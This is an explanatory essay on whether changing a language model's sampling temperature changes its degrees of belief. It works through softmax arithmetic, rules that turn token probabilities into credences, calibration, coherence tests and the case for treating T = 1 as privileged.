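# Whether changing sampling temperature changes what a language model believes

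## What does the temperature setting do, and what would it mean for it to change a belief?

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text. The temperature setting makes those probabilities more lopsided or more even before software picks one continuation at random. Changing the temperature doesn't alter anything the model learned in training, but its effect on the answers can look like a change in belief. Suppose a model is asked "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" many times, and it answers Yes 80% of the time and No the rest. If the temperature is halved, it answers Yes 94% of the time. Has the model become more confident that Fincher directed the film?

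### From a text to an answer

Language models read and write in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, follow a text through the network. Each token in the text becomes a list of numbers, and a stack of layers refines those lists in the light of the tokens around them. The last layer then outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next, but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. A formula called the softmax converts them:

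$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive while keeping the tokens in the same order, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first draw might be "David" and the next "Fincher". Deployed systems apply the temperature at each draw (token-by-token rescaling). Applying it once to the probabilities of complete responses (whole-response rescaling) generally gives different results. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that this is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary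 of 100,000 tokens and answers ten tokens long, that sum has 10<sup>50</sup> terms.

The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability of finding a system in a given state depends on the state's energy divided by the temperature. The logit corresponds to energy with the sign reversed. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same adjustment to test whether a set of predicted probabilities varied too much or too little. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that in language models the setting is typically applied when the model generates text, not during training.

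Traditionally, whoever sends the request chooses the temperature, but some developers now prevent or discourage changing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature to anything but the default. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 for that generation of models and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance.

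### The arithmetic behind 80% and 94%

This example ignores all of the vocabulary except two answers, Yes with a logit of 1.386 and No with a logit of 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 4 and 1, so Yes gets 4/5, or 0.80. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles both logits, the exponentials become 16 and 1, and Yes gets 16/17, or 0.94. At T = 2 the exponentials are 2 and 1, so Yes gets 0.67. At T = 0.1 the odds on Yes are about a million to one. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention this setting means always taking the most likely token, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. Very high temperatures move the two answers towards equal probability.

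What happens to the odds is simpler than what happens to the probabilities. Divide the softmax expression for Yes by the one for No and take the logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{Yes}}(T)}{p_{\text{No}}(T)} = \frac{z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{Yes}}(1)}{p_{\text{No}}(1)}$$

Temperature only divides the log-odds by T. Another way to apply it is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, 0.8² is 0.64 and 0.2² is 0.04, and 0.64/0.68 is again 0.94. Mattei and Loureiro show that the two methods always agree, so anyone who has the probabilities can apply a temperature without the logits.

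Lowering the temperature changes probabilities differently from the way evidence would. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, evidence adds an amount to the log-odds. Evidence strong enough to move 0.80 to 0.94 would also move 0.50 to 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.50. Halving the temperature also moves 0.80 to 0.94, but it leaves 0.50 unchanged and lowers 0.20 to 0.06. It does this for every question, whether about film directors or the boiling point of water, and it can never reverse the order of two tokens.

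A real vocabulary also contains many irrelevant tokens, which gain probability as the temperature rises. Suppose that Yes and No share 99% of the probability in the same four-to-one ratio, and that the last 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens. At T = 2, Yes falls to about 8%, No falls to about 4%, and the irrelevant tokens together take 88%. The ratio of Yes to No is still two to one, as the formula requires. A person who grows less sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, however, does not usually start giving irrelevant answers. Sun and Zhang (2025) encountered this effect in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, where they had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a shopper choosing between brands of diapers. Above a temperature of 1.8, the responses turned into nonsense.

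### Credence, full belief and calibration

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that, together with a person's desires, cause that person's actions. Having a credence is different from having a belief about a probability. For example, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) note in *Are language models rational?* that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France.

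Full belief is all-or-nothing, in that one either believes that Paris is in France or doesn't. Whether temperature can change it depends on how full belief relates to credence. If full belief means any credence above some threshold, say 0.9, then halving the temperature in the *Fight Club* example would take the model from not believing to believing. If it means favouring one answer over its rivals, temperature can't change it, because the order of the answers stays the same.

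Getting credences from token probabilities requires a rule. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking the model whether a proposition is the case, then dividing the total probability of all the ways of assenting by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. Replies that do neither are excluded. In the two-answer example, this rule gives 0.80 using the probabilities at T = 1 and 0.94 using those at T = 0.5, so we also need to specify which probabilities to use.

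A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model puts 0.80 on its favoured answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are correct. At T = 0.5, its confidence rises to 0.94 but its favoured answers stay the same, so 80 are still correct and the model is now overconfident. The 0.94 is a poor guide to the truth, but it could still be the model's credence, since people often hold overconfident credences.

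Whether a model has beliefs to change may also depend on how it was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions, please human raters or earn rewards. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is defective if it is false, but that nothing in a base model is defective for that reason, because its job is to predict how texts continue, whether or not they are true. On their argument, a base model may represent the world without believing anything, while further training that rewards truthful answers could give a model beliefs. However, Mattei and Loureiro report that models tend to be fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that later reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make this calibration worse. This makes it harder to infer beliefs from probabilities, because the models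 that are better candidates for having beliefs may well have less reliable probabilities. How far post-training changes belief, rather than only shifting probability towards responses that were already likely, is a separate question.

### Three positions on the puzzle

**Temperature edits belief.** On this view, the probabilities the system samples from are the model's credences, so a model at T = 0.5 has a credence of 0.94 that Fincher directed the film. Technical work often adopts something like this view for convenience. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study models that copy strings of zeros and ones, so each step has two options. They give the two-option formula above, remark that a model at another temperature "may be seen as" a model at temperature 1 with a different level of confidence, and then drop temperature from the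 proof. This is harmless for their purposes, since the proof concerns only the probability of copying errors, and two systems with the same output probabilities make errors equally often. The puzzle is whether the two systems are alike in anything beyond those probabilities.

If changing the temperature changes what a model believes, then a model whose probability for an answer rises from 0.80 to 0.94 when the temperature is lowered should behave like a model trained to assign it 0.94. It should bet more on the answer, hedge less, and draw further conclusions that reflect the higher confidence. The rescaled probabilities should also be at least as consistent across related questions as the original ones were.

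A good test case is stated confidence, the probability a model writes out as part of its answer. Suppose that at T = 1 the model mostly writes "80%" when asked how sure it is, with some scatter. Lowering the temperature makes the most common reply even more common, so on the arithmetic alone we would expect "80%" more often and less scatter. If the credence itself had changed, the replies should drift towards "94%".

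**Temperature changes only how a fixed belief state is expressed.** On this view, the model's confidence stays fixed and temperature distorts what an observer sees of it, much as turning a volume knob leaves the recording unchanged. Keeling and Street give the main argument. They reason that if a language model has credences, these are presumably encoded in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, whereas temperature is set from outside. The same weights and question yield a different spread of answers at every setting, so the spread can't be a reliable sign of the credence. They think treating one setting as privileged might solve this problem, and the most obvious candidate is the value used in training, which is typically 1.

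Other researchers build the view into their work. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats temperature as mainly altering the randomness of sampling, not the underlying reasoning process. *Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) builds the distinction into a method for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once and revise them over several rounds. The method carries the unscaled probabilities, called the "belief state", from round to round and applies temperature only when committing to a particular token. This shows that one can build a system in which temperature doesn't change the "belief state", but it doesn't show that the name is accurate.

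One part of the fixed-state view follows from the softmax formula and needs no experiment. T enters the formula only after the network has computed its logits, so for identical text the network's internal calculation is the same at every temperature. Someone who holds that temperature changes belief must therefore locate belief in the output probabilities or in the whole system of network plus sampler. In a long answer, however, temperature does affect the network's internal states indirectly, because a different draw produces a different text, which the network reads at the next step. On the fixed-state view, every such difference should come from the text and disappear when an experimenter holds the text constant.

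**There is no single belief state to edit or express.** The model may not have one credence in the proposition. The other two positions assume that it does, and disagree about whether the temperature setting changes it. Keeling and Street themselves consider the evidence that language models have credences inconclusive, and they note that models can give different probabilities to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the two questions are equivalent.

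In Sun and Zhang's diaper study, different ways of measuring a model's preference gave different results. They held the price of Huggies at 30 cents, varied the price of Pampers, and ran the simulated shopper 1,000 times at each price. The share of runs in which it chose Pampers fell as the price of Pampers rose. When they instead asked the model for the probability of each choice, its stated figure for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% across all prices. Requiring a one-word answer made the response to price more abrupt. Sun and Zhang use "model belief" as a label for the token probabilities and take no stand on whether a model believes anything. Their study also concerns an imaginary purchase, so it doesn't settle whether these measures would disagree on factual claims, such as those about film directors.

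If there is no single state, changing the temperature should change some measures of confidence but not others, and no setting should make them all agree. On the fixed-state view, correcting for the distortion should make answer frequencies, stated confidence and answers to reworded questions all begin to converge on the same number.

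## Can next-token probabilities be read as degrees of belief at all?

The output distribution assigns probabilities to words, whereas credences are about propositions. The view that temperature changes belief assumes that this distribution contains the model's credences. In the *Fight Club* example, 0.80 is the probability that "Yes" comes next in a particular text. It can be the strength of the model's belief that David Fincher directed the film only if a rule converts probabilities of words into probabilities of propositions, and the resulting number behaves as a degree of belief would.

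### From the word "Yes" to a credence

Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and try out three. The simple principle sets the model's credence in a proposition X equal to the probability of the token "Yes", given a prompt $s_X$ that asks the model to affirm or deny X:

$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

Suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model puts 0.50 on "Yes", 0.14 on other ways of agreeing such as "sure" and "absolutely", 0.16 on "No" and its equivalents, and 0.20 on everything else. The simple principle gives a credence of 0.50. That is too low, because "sure" affirms the proposition just as "Yes" does, and the split between them is a matter of style. The additive principle therefore sums over the set $C_{\text{Yes}}$, which contains "Yes" and every token that means the same:

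$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)$$

Now the credence is 0.64. But models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything (Keeling and Street suggest "triangle" and "Basingstoke"). As a result, the credence that Fincher directed the film and the credence that he didn't add up to only 0.80. The normalised principle corrects for this by dividing by the total probability of affirming or denying:

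$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

This gives 0.64/0.80, which is 0.80.

Hofweber and colleagues take almost the same route, and they think it succeeds. Their rule, the Minimal Assent Connection, covers whole replies as well as single tokens, so "I couldn't agree more" counts as agreement. Write $q_p$ for the question "Is it the case that p?", $A$ for the set of replies that assent to it and $D$ for the set that dissent. The total probabilities of assent and dissent, and the credence they yield, are:

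$$a(p) = \sum_{r \in A} P(r \mid q_p) \qquad d(p) = \sum_{r \in D} P(r \mid q_p)$$

$$cr(p) = \frac{a(p)}{a(p) + d(p)}$$

Forcing the model to answer only "yes" or "no" would avoid the sums, but they prefer not to do this because it changes either the model or the text it is continuing. For practical purposes, they allow a Yes-No approximation, which counts only those two words, and leave its accuracy for a given model to be tested experimentally.

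### "Probably", and other trouble

Keeling and Street reject even the normalised principle. A model can also answer "probably", "unlikely" or "unsure", and these words express an attitude to the proposition as much as "Yes" does. If we count "Yes" and exclude "triangle" because of what they mean, we have no good reason to leave out "probably". Including it is hard too, because we then have to combine how likely the word is with how much confidence it expresses. If a model puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", it isn't obvious what single number should result.

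Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers from their definition of a model's credence, because a model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and we couldn't check this if such phrases helped define the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

That works for "quite sure", but "probably" contains no flat assertion of p to extract. Leaving out "probably" replies can matter a great deal. If a model answers "Probably" 95% of the time, "Yes" 4.9% of the time and "No" 0.1% of the time, the definition gives a credence of 0.98, based only on the 5% of replies that are "Yes" or "No". The usual reply suggests a credence well below that.

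A separate problem is that models can give different probabilities when a question is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. Any bridge principle therefore has to favour one wording, and Keeling and Street think the choice is arbitrary. The Minimal Assent Connection fixes the wording as "Is it the case that p?", which produces a definite number but no reason to prefer it to the numbers other wordings would produce. Averaging over many wordings might help, though Keeling and Street argue in a footnote about a similar idea that we would still need a reason to expect the average to track the credence.

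Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their definition. It captures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, so it fails for a model that can lie. It yields a number for any language model, including base models, which on their view have no beliefs. It doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, because they regard that as a requirement of rationality, which a believer can fail to meet. A model with badly inconsistent numbers therefore still has credences on their account.

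They also expect a stronger belief to be harder to give up in the face of new evidence. Suppose a user supplies evidence that someone else directed *Fight Club*, and the model's logit for "Yes" falls towards its logit for "No". The favoured answer changes when the two logits cross, and dividing both by T does not change where they cross. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.80 to 0.94, but the same evidence is still enough to reverse the answer, so by this test, at least, the belief is no stronger than before.

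### A biased coin

Both accounts assume that a model's probability of saying "Yes" should rise and fall with its confidence. Wagner and Abend (2026) dispute this in *Express Your Doubts*, arguing that a probability distribution over the same few words can serve three different purposes, and that the ideal distribution is different for each.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the ideal probability for a model to give the word "heads" depends on the model's task. If the task is to predict text, the ideal probability is how often writers put that word next, which may be more or less than 70%. (Models tend to favour heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair.) If the task is to guess correctly as often as possible, the ideal probability is 1, because always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads 70% of the time and tails otherwise is right only 0.7² + 0.3², or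 58%, of the time. If the task is to estimate the chance of heads, the ideal probability is 0.7.

The probability that a text says something happened can differ from the probability that it happened, because people don't report what they see in proportion to how often it happens. Language models have associated bananas with green more than they should, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. When a writer is predicting something they haven't seen, the two probabilities can also differ because the writer's estimate may be wrong, and even a writer with the right estimate has no reason to pick answers at random in proportion to it.

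Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to ordinary factual questions. Suppose two models are asked when Mark Bils was born and give the same date, one flatly and the other with "I think" and "not sure". If neither model has a better date to offer, both should give this one every time, so the date needn't have a higher probability in the model that states it flatly. On their view, much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error, because a generation probability reflects which answer is best to give and nobody should have expected it to match the chance of being right, which the hedge expresses.

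Their argument is about the probabilities of events in the world, but it also applies to credences. A well-informed agent's credence in heads is 0.7, but a model that predicts text or gives the best response need not reproduce that number. This is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, who think that a model acquires beliefs through further training that rewards truthful answers. If such training teaches the model to give the best answer, then a model with a credence of 0.7 should say "Yes" every time, and the Minimal Assent Connection would put its credence at 1. The rule would then give the wrong credence for the same models that they think have beliefs.

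In practice, training by reward probably leaves a model somewhere between its original distribution and one that puts all the probability on a single answer. Wagner and Abend note that developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model near its original distribution. The resulting probabilities are harder to interpret because they reflect both how writers talk and which answer earned the most reward.

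Lowering the temperature also moves probability towards the favoured answer, from 0.70 towards 1 in the coin example. Wagner and Abend describe a predictor as a learned distribution followed by a decision function that picks an output, and always choosing the most likely token is one such function. In their terms, lowering the temperature looks like moving from estimating towards guessing without changing the estimate. But this reading works only if the distribution at T = 1 was a good estimate, which they deny.

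### Asking for the number

Wagner and Abend would rather have the model write the probability down, which they call second-order prediction because the model is predicting a probability. They argue mainly that this removes the conflict between being accurate and reporting uncertainty. A model that always aims for the best answer will say "heads" when asked to guess the coin's outcome, but "70%" when asked for the probability of heads. Second-order prediction also deals with replies like "probably heads", which can be read as verbal reports of a probability. If we instead add up token probabilities by meaning, we have to decide which outcome such a reply belongs to.

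They accept that current models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, that words and round numbers are coarse, and that listing every option with its probability becomes impractical for long outputs. They see these as weaknesses of the models that better training could remove. Correcting token probabilities, by contrast, would mean changing the training text or the training objective.

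Stated probabilities have their own problems as evidence of belief, though. Keeling and Street point out that software draws a stated figure at random, just as it draws any other answer, so whether a single report matches the model's credence is partly luck. Good calibration is enough for someone who only wants a weather forecast, but it doesn't prove belief, since a model could produce good figures by imitating a well-calibrated person.

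*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether the probabilities that language models state are consistent with each other. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists only if the probabilities used as prices are inconsistent. In one case, a model gave a stock's return a 0.4000 probability of falling in one range, 0.3833 of falling in the next range up, and 0.8167 of falling in either. A bettor could buy one-dollar bets on the two ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a one-dollar bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the return, so the bettor keeps about 3.3 cents.

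Andrews and Sarkar put 14 such questions, each in a separate session, to 15 models for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models were about equally accurate, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold. They caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs. Still, their results suggest that it would be unwise to give one answer for all language models, because GPT-OSS-120B's answers are much easier to interpret as credences than Mistral's.

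### What a belief has to do inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that answers alone will settle the matter. Economists can get people to reveal their credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and might not want it. But researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's internal activity as it processes a statement and estimates whether the network represents that statement as true.

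They set four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are meant to help explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence:** it should come close to obeying logic or the rules of probability, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
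- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it to work out what to output.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and satisfying one is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined some probes that were over 80% accurate at telling true statements from false ones when the test statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently picked up something other than truth. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be perfectly coherent. To test for use, researchers can alter the activity that seems to mark "Paris is in France" as true and see whether the model's answers get worse.

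These conditions are for internal representations, but we can also apply them to the output probabilities. We can check the probabilities for accuracy and coherence in the usual way. They have trouble meeting the use condition, because a belief should help the model arrive at an output distribution, and these probabilities are that distribution. The 0.80 is also not fed back into the network afterwards. At the next step, the network receives the word that the software drew, along with its own earlier internal activity, which temperature did not change. By this standard, token probabilities are at best evidence about a belief represented earlier in the computation.

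A degree of belief should also respond to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave how beliefs change over time for later work, but *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It measured confidence by stated probability, token probability and repeated sampling. Helpful evidence raised confidence on every measure. On a set of science questions, for instance, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Irrelevant passages lowered it to 0.71, though they should have left it unchanged. Evidence against the right answer had no reliable effect on confidence, except that GPT-4o's stated confidence fell. These responses don't closely follow Bayes' rule, though newer models may do better.

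### More confident about the harder question

Many researchers estimate confidence by asking a question repeatedly and counting the answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, spell out what this takes for granted. For a question x and an answer class y, let g be the share of sampled replies that fall in the class and c the model's credence that the answer is correct. Their assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness, is that the two are equal at the temperature used for the test:

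$$g(x, y) = c(x, y)$$

They stress that this isn't true by definition. The randomness in g comes from the sampler, while c expresses uncertainty about the world.

One test by Matta and colleagues uses questions that take two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", and easier versions that supply the first step, such as "Where was David Fincher born?" Anyone who answers the harder question correctly by working through both steps must also know the answer to the easier one, so confidence in the harder one should never be greater. They took 1,500 questions of this kind from a public dataset and sampled 16 answers to each version at T = 0.5 from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A language model grouped the answers by meaning, and confidence was measured as the share of answers in the largest group. Qwen was more confident about the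 harder question in 31.0% of cases. The rates for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%, but their standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 usable questions per model.

Matta and colleagues say that such a violation occurs either because the model's credences are incoherent or because sampling faithfulness is false, but there are at least two other possible causes.

One source of violations is a mistake about the first step. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and is 90% sure that Tarantino was born in Knoxville. Asked where the film's director was born, it will confidently answer "Knoxville". Told that the director was Fincher, it may have little idea where he was born. This counts as a violation, but it isn't incoherent, because the model has reasoned sensibly from one false belief.

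Chance can also affect results based on sixteen draws. If a model's most common answer had a true frequency of 0.8 on both versions, the harder version would still show the higher frequency about 41% of the time. That is a worst case, because the easier version should usually have a clear lead, but some of the 31% could be noise. Matta and colleagues argue against noise because sensitivity to rewording grew as they used more samples. This is stronger evidence for the rewording result than for the comparison between harder and easier questions.

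They also offer a way to tell an incoherent model from a faulty measurement. If the measure gives stable results when the wording changes and the violations remain, the model's beliefs are incoherent. By that standard, the 31% doesn't show that the model is incoherent, because rewording a question shifted the sampled confidence by 0.163 on average. They still describe the violations as failures of the model.

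If sampling frequencies match the model's credences at T = 0.5, they generally can't match those same credences at T = 1. Sampling faithfulness is therefore a different assumption at each temperature, and the 31% figure describes frequencies at T = 0.5. If temperature changes what the model believes, the figure can be read as a finding about its beliefs at that setting, but if its beliefs stay fixed, some of the violations may come from the temperature setting rather than from its beliefs.

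The other measures in the study did no better overall. When Matta and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence, or used the probability it gave the token "True" when judging its own answer, the violation rate fell to about 5%. But this was because the model was nearly certain of almost everything, which left little room for one confidence to exceed another. It was nearly certain even of answers that contradicted each other. Confidence in the different answers to a single question should add up to 1, but the totals were off by four or five on average.

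### Absent, irrational or badly measured?

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a system that breaks the rules of rationality from one to which the rules don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but the rules don't apply to a toaster because it has no beliefs. If a language model gives incoherent answers, it might belong to either group, or we might just have measured its credences badly.

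The clearest evidence of bad measurement is in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026). They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. For every label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. When they used the first token of the reply and counted only "yes" and "no", much as the Yes-No approximation does, the sums missed 1 by 0.293 on average. When the model stated its probabilities, the sums missed by 0.122. The token probabilities tended to add up to less than 1, and the stated ones to slightly more. The weights and questions were the same, so at least some of the incoherence must come from the measurement method.

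In 196 of the 480 pairs, the token probabilities favored rejecting both a statement and its negation. Changing the temperature can't fix this when the choice is between two tokens, because rescaling never moves a probability across 0.5. The word "not" didn't cause the problem either, since the model was just as unlikely to agree when the negation was rephrased to ask whether one of the other two labels applied.

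Li and colleagues compared these results with Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities instead of text. Wagner and Abend make an exception for models trained specifically to estimate probabilities, and Jev did do better, with an average miss of 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14. Coherence also varies with the model and the test. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone when tested in English. But on items where probability should rise or fall steadily with some quantity, about 30% of their judgements moved the wrong way.

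Bad measurement may not explain all of a model's apparent incoherence, and there is a good argument that real incoherence would be a fault. Hofweber and colleagues take this argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation. One of them is true and the other false, so the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total error of 0.50 whichever was true. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whichever statements are true. A system that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

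A language model learns to predict text, and the text contradicts itself. When a model gives inconsistent answers, Hofweber and colleagues say, it may have incoherent beliefs, or it may be correctly predicting inconsistent text. Telling these apart would require controlling how coherent the training text is. They describe related work that does this by training a model from scratch on partly artificial data, and they report that the model's probabilities seem to track how incoherent the data was. They take this as evidence that rational norms apply to the model to some extent. But a pure text predictor should show the same pattern, so the result could equally be a sign that the model is copying its data faithfully.

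That leaves the possibility that there are no credences to measure. Incoherence alone is weak evidence for this, because people violate the rules of probability too, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. Stronger evidence would be that every way of measuring confidence gave a different answer and none helped predict what the model did next. The experiments on Qwen found some disagreement between measures, but they didn't test whether any of them predicted the model's behavior.

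Bad measurement can explain incoherent answers only if a model's credences are distinct from its output probabilities, so that a poor question or an odd temperature can misrepresent them. The view that temperature changes belief requires the two to be identical. Someone who holds that view has to say that Qwen3.8-27B really did disbelieve both a statement and its negation 196 times, and that its beliefs would have changed with the wording of the question.

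## Is there one temperature at which the output shows the model's own probabilities?

Even if a model's credences are distinct from its output probabilities, the probabilities might reflect the credences well at one temperature and distort them at the others. Keeling and Street consider this as a reply to their own argument that a model's confidence can't be inferred from how often it gives each answer.

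### A setting that belongs to the user

The user picks the temperature, but the model's credences, if it has any, are presumably in its weights. Keeling and Street conclude that answer frequencies can't reliably indicate those credences, because the frequencies change with the temperature.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because anyone who knows the temperature can undo its effect. In the *Fight Club* example, halving the log-odds of the 94% frequency at T = 0.5 gives the 80% that the same model would produce at T = 1. With short answers and enough draws, the frequencies at one temperature contain the same information as the frequencies at any other. But we still lack a reason to call 80% the model's confidence rather than 94%.

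Top-p sampling, which many systems use, can also make answer frequencies differ from the model's own probabilities. It draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.80 and p is 0.75, the group contains only "Yes", so the model answers "Yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest setting p = 1, which keeps every token.

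One suggestion is to use the temperature the developers used in training, typically 1. The probabilities at that temperature are the network's estimates of which token comes next, because training scored them at that temperature and adjusted the weights to improve them. The number 1 is arbitrary, since if the developers had divided every logit by 2 throughout training, the network could have learned logits twice as large and given the same probabilities.

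Keeling and Street don't develop this reply further, but they add that we need some positive reason to count even an undistorted distribution as evidence of credences. Research on calibration makes the case for T = 1 much stronger, but it also shows the limits of that case.

### Why training should leave nothing to gain

Base models learn by minimising log loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimises their expected loss by reporting their actual probabilities.

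Suppose that "Yes" really does follow a certain kind of text 80% of the time. A model that gives it probability q has an expected loss of

$$-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.500, when q is 0.80. At T = 0.5, q rises to 0.94 and the loss rises to 0.615, because the loss is large in the 20% of cases where "No" comes next. At T = 2, q falls to 0.67 and the loss is 0.544.

A proper loss alone doesn't show that a real network reports good probabilities, since no network reaches the lowest possible loss. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a weaker condition is enough for a form of calibration. The condition is that no simple adjustment of the finished predictions would reduce the loss by much. They also prove that when predictions are nearly calibrated, such adjustments can reduce the loss only slightly.

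A network's last layer produces the logits by multiplying its inputs by a table of weights, so halving those weights and any constants the layer adds has exactly the same effect as setting T = 2. If a base model gave better predictions at T = 2 than at T = 1, training could have made the same improvement by shrinking that one layer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of argument about another one-number adjustment, which multiplies every text probability above some threshold by a common factor. It shows that the model's miscalibration at that threshold equals the rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1. A miscalibrated model can therefore always be improved by such an adjustment, and training should find the improvement if the network can represent it.

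Mattei and Loureiro give the corresponding result for temperature. Write β for 1/T and L for the average log loss over n examples, where $y_i$ is the correct answer to example $x_i$. Then:

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln p_\beta(y_i\mid x_i)}_{\text{average loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{y} p_\beta(y\mid x_i)\ln p_\beta(y\mid x_i)\right)}_{\text{loss the model itself expects}}\right)$$

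The second quantity, also called the entropy of the predictions, is the average loss the model would have if each answer were correct exactly as often as its probability implies. The loss is lowest where the two quantities are equal, so T = 1 is the best temperature when the model's average loss at T = 1 equals the entropy of its predictions. Mattei and Loureiro show that L is convex in β, so there is normally only one such point. The exceptions are a model that ranks every answer equally, for which temperature makes no difference, and one whose top-ranked answer is always right, for which the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0.

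Take a model that gives probability 0.80 to its favoured answer on each of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Favoured answers that are right | Average loss at T = 1 | Loss the model expects | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its answer on each of 100 questions. If 70 answers are right, the model is overconfident, and a higher temperature would help. If 90 are right, it is underconfident, and a lower temperature would help. If 80 are right, the best single temperature is 1, even if the model's accuracy varies by subject. For example, if it got 35 of 50 history questions and 45 of 50 geography questions right, history alone would call for a higher temperature and geography alone for a lower one.

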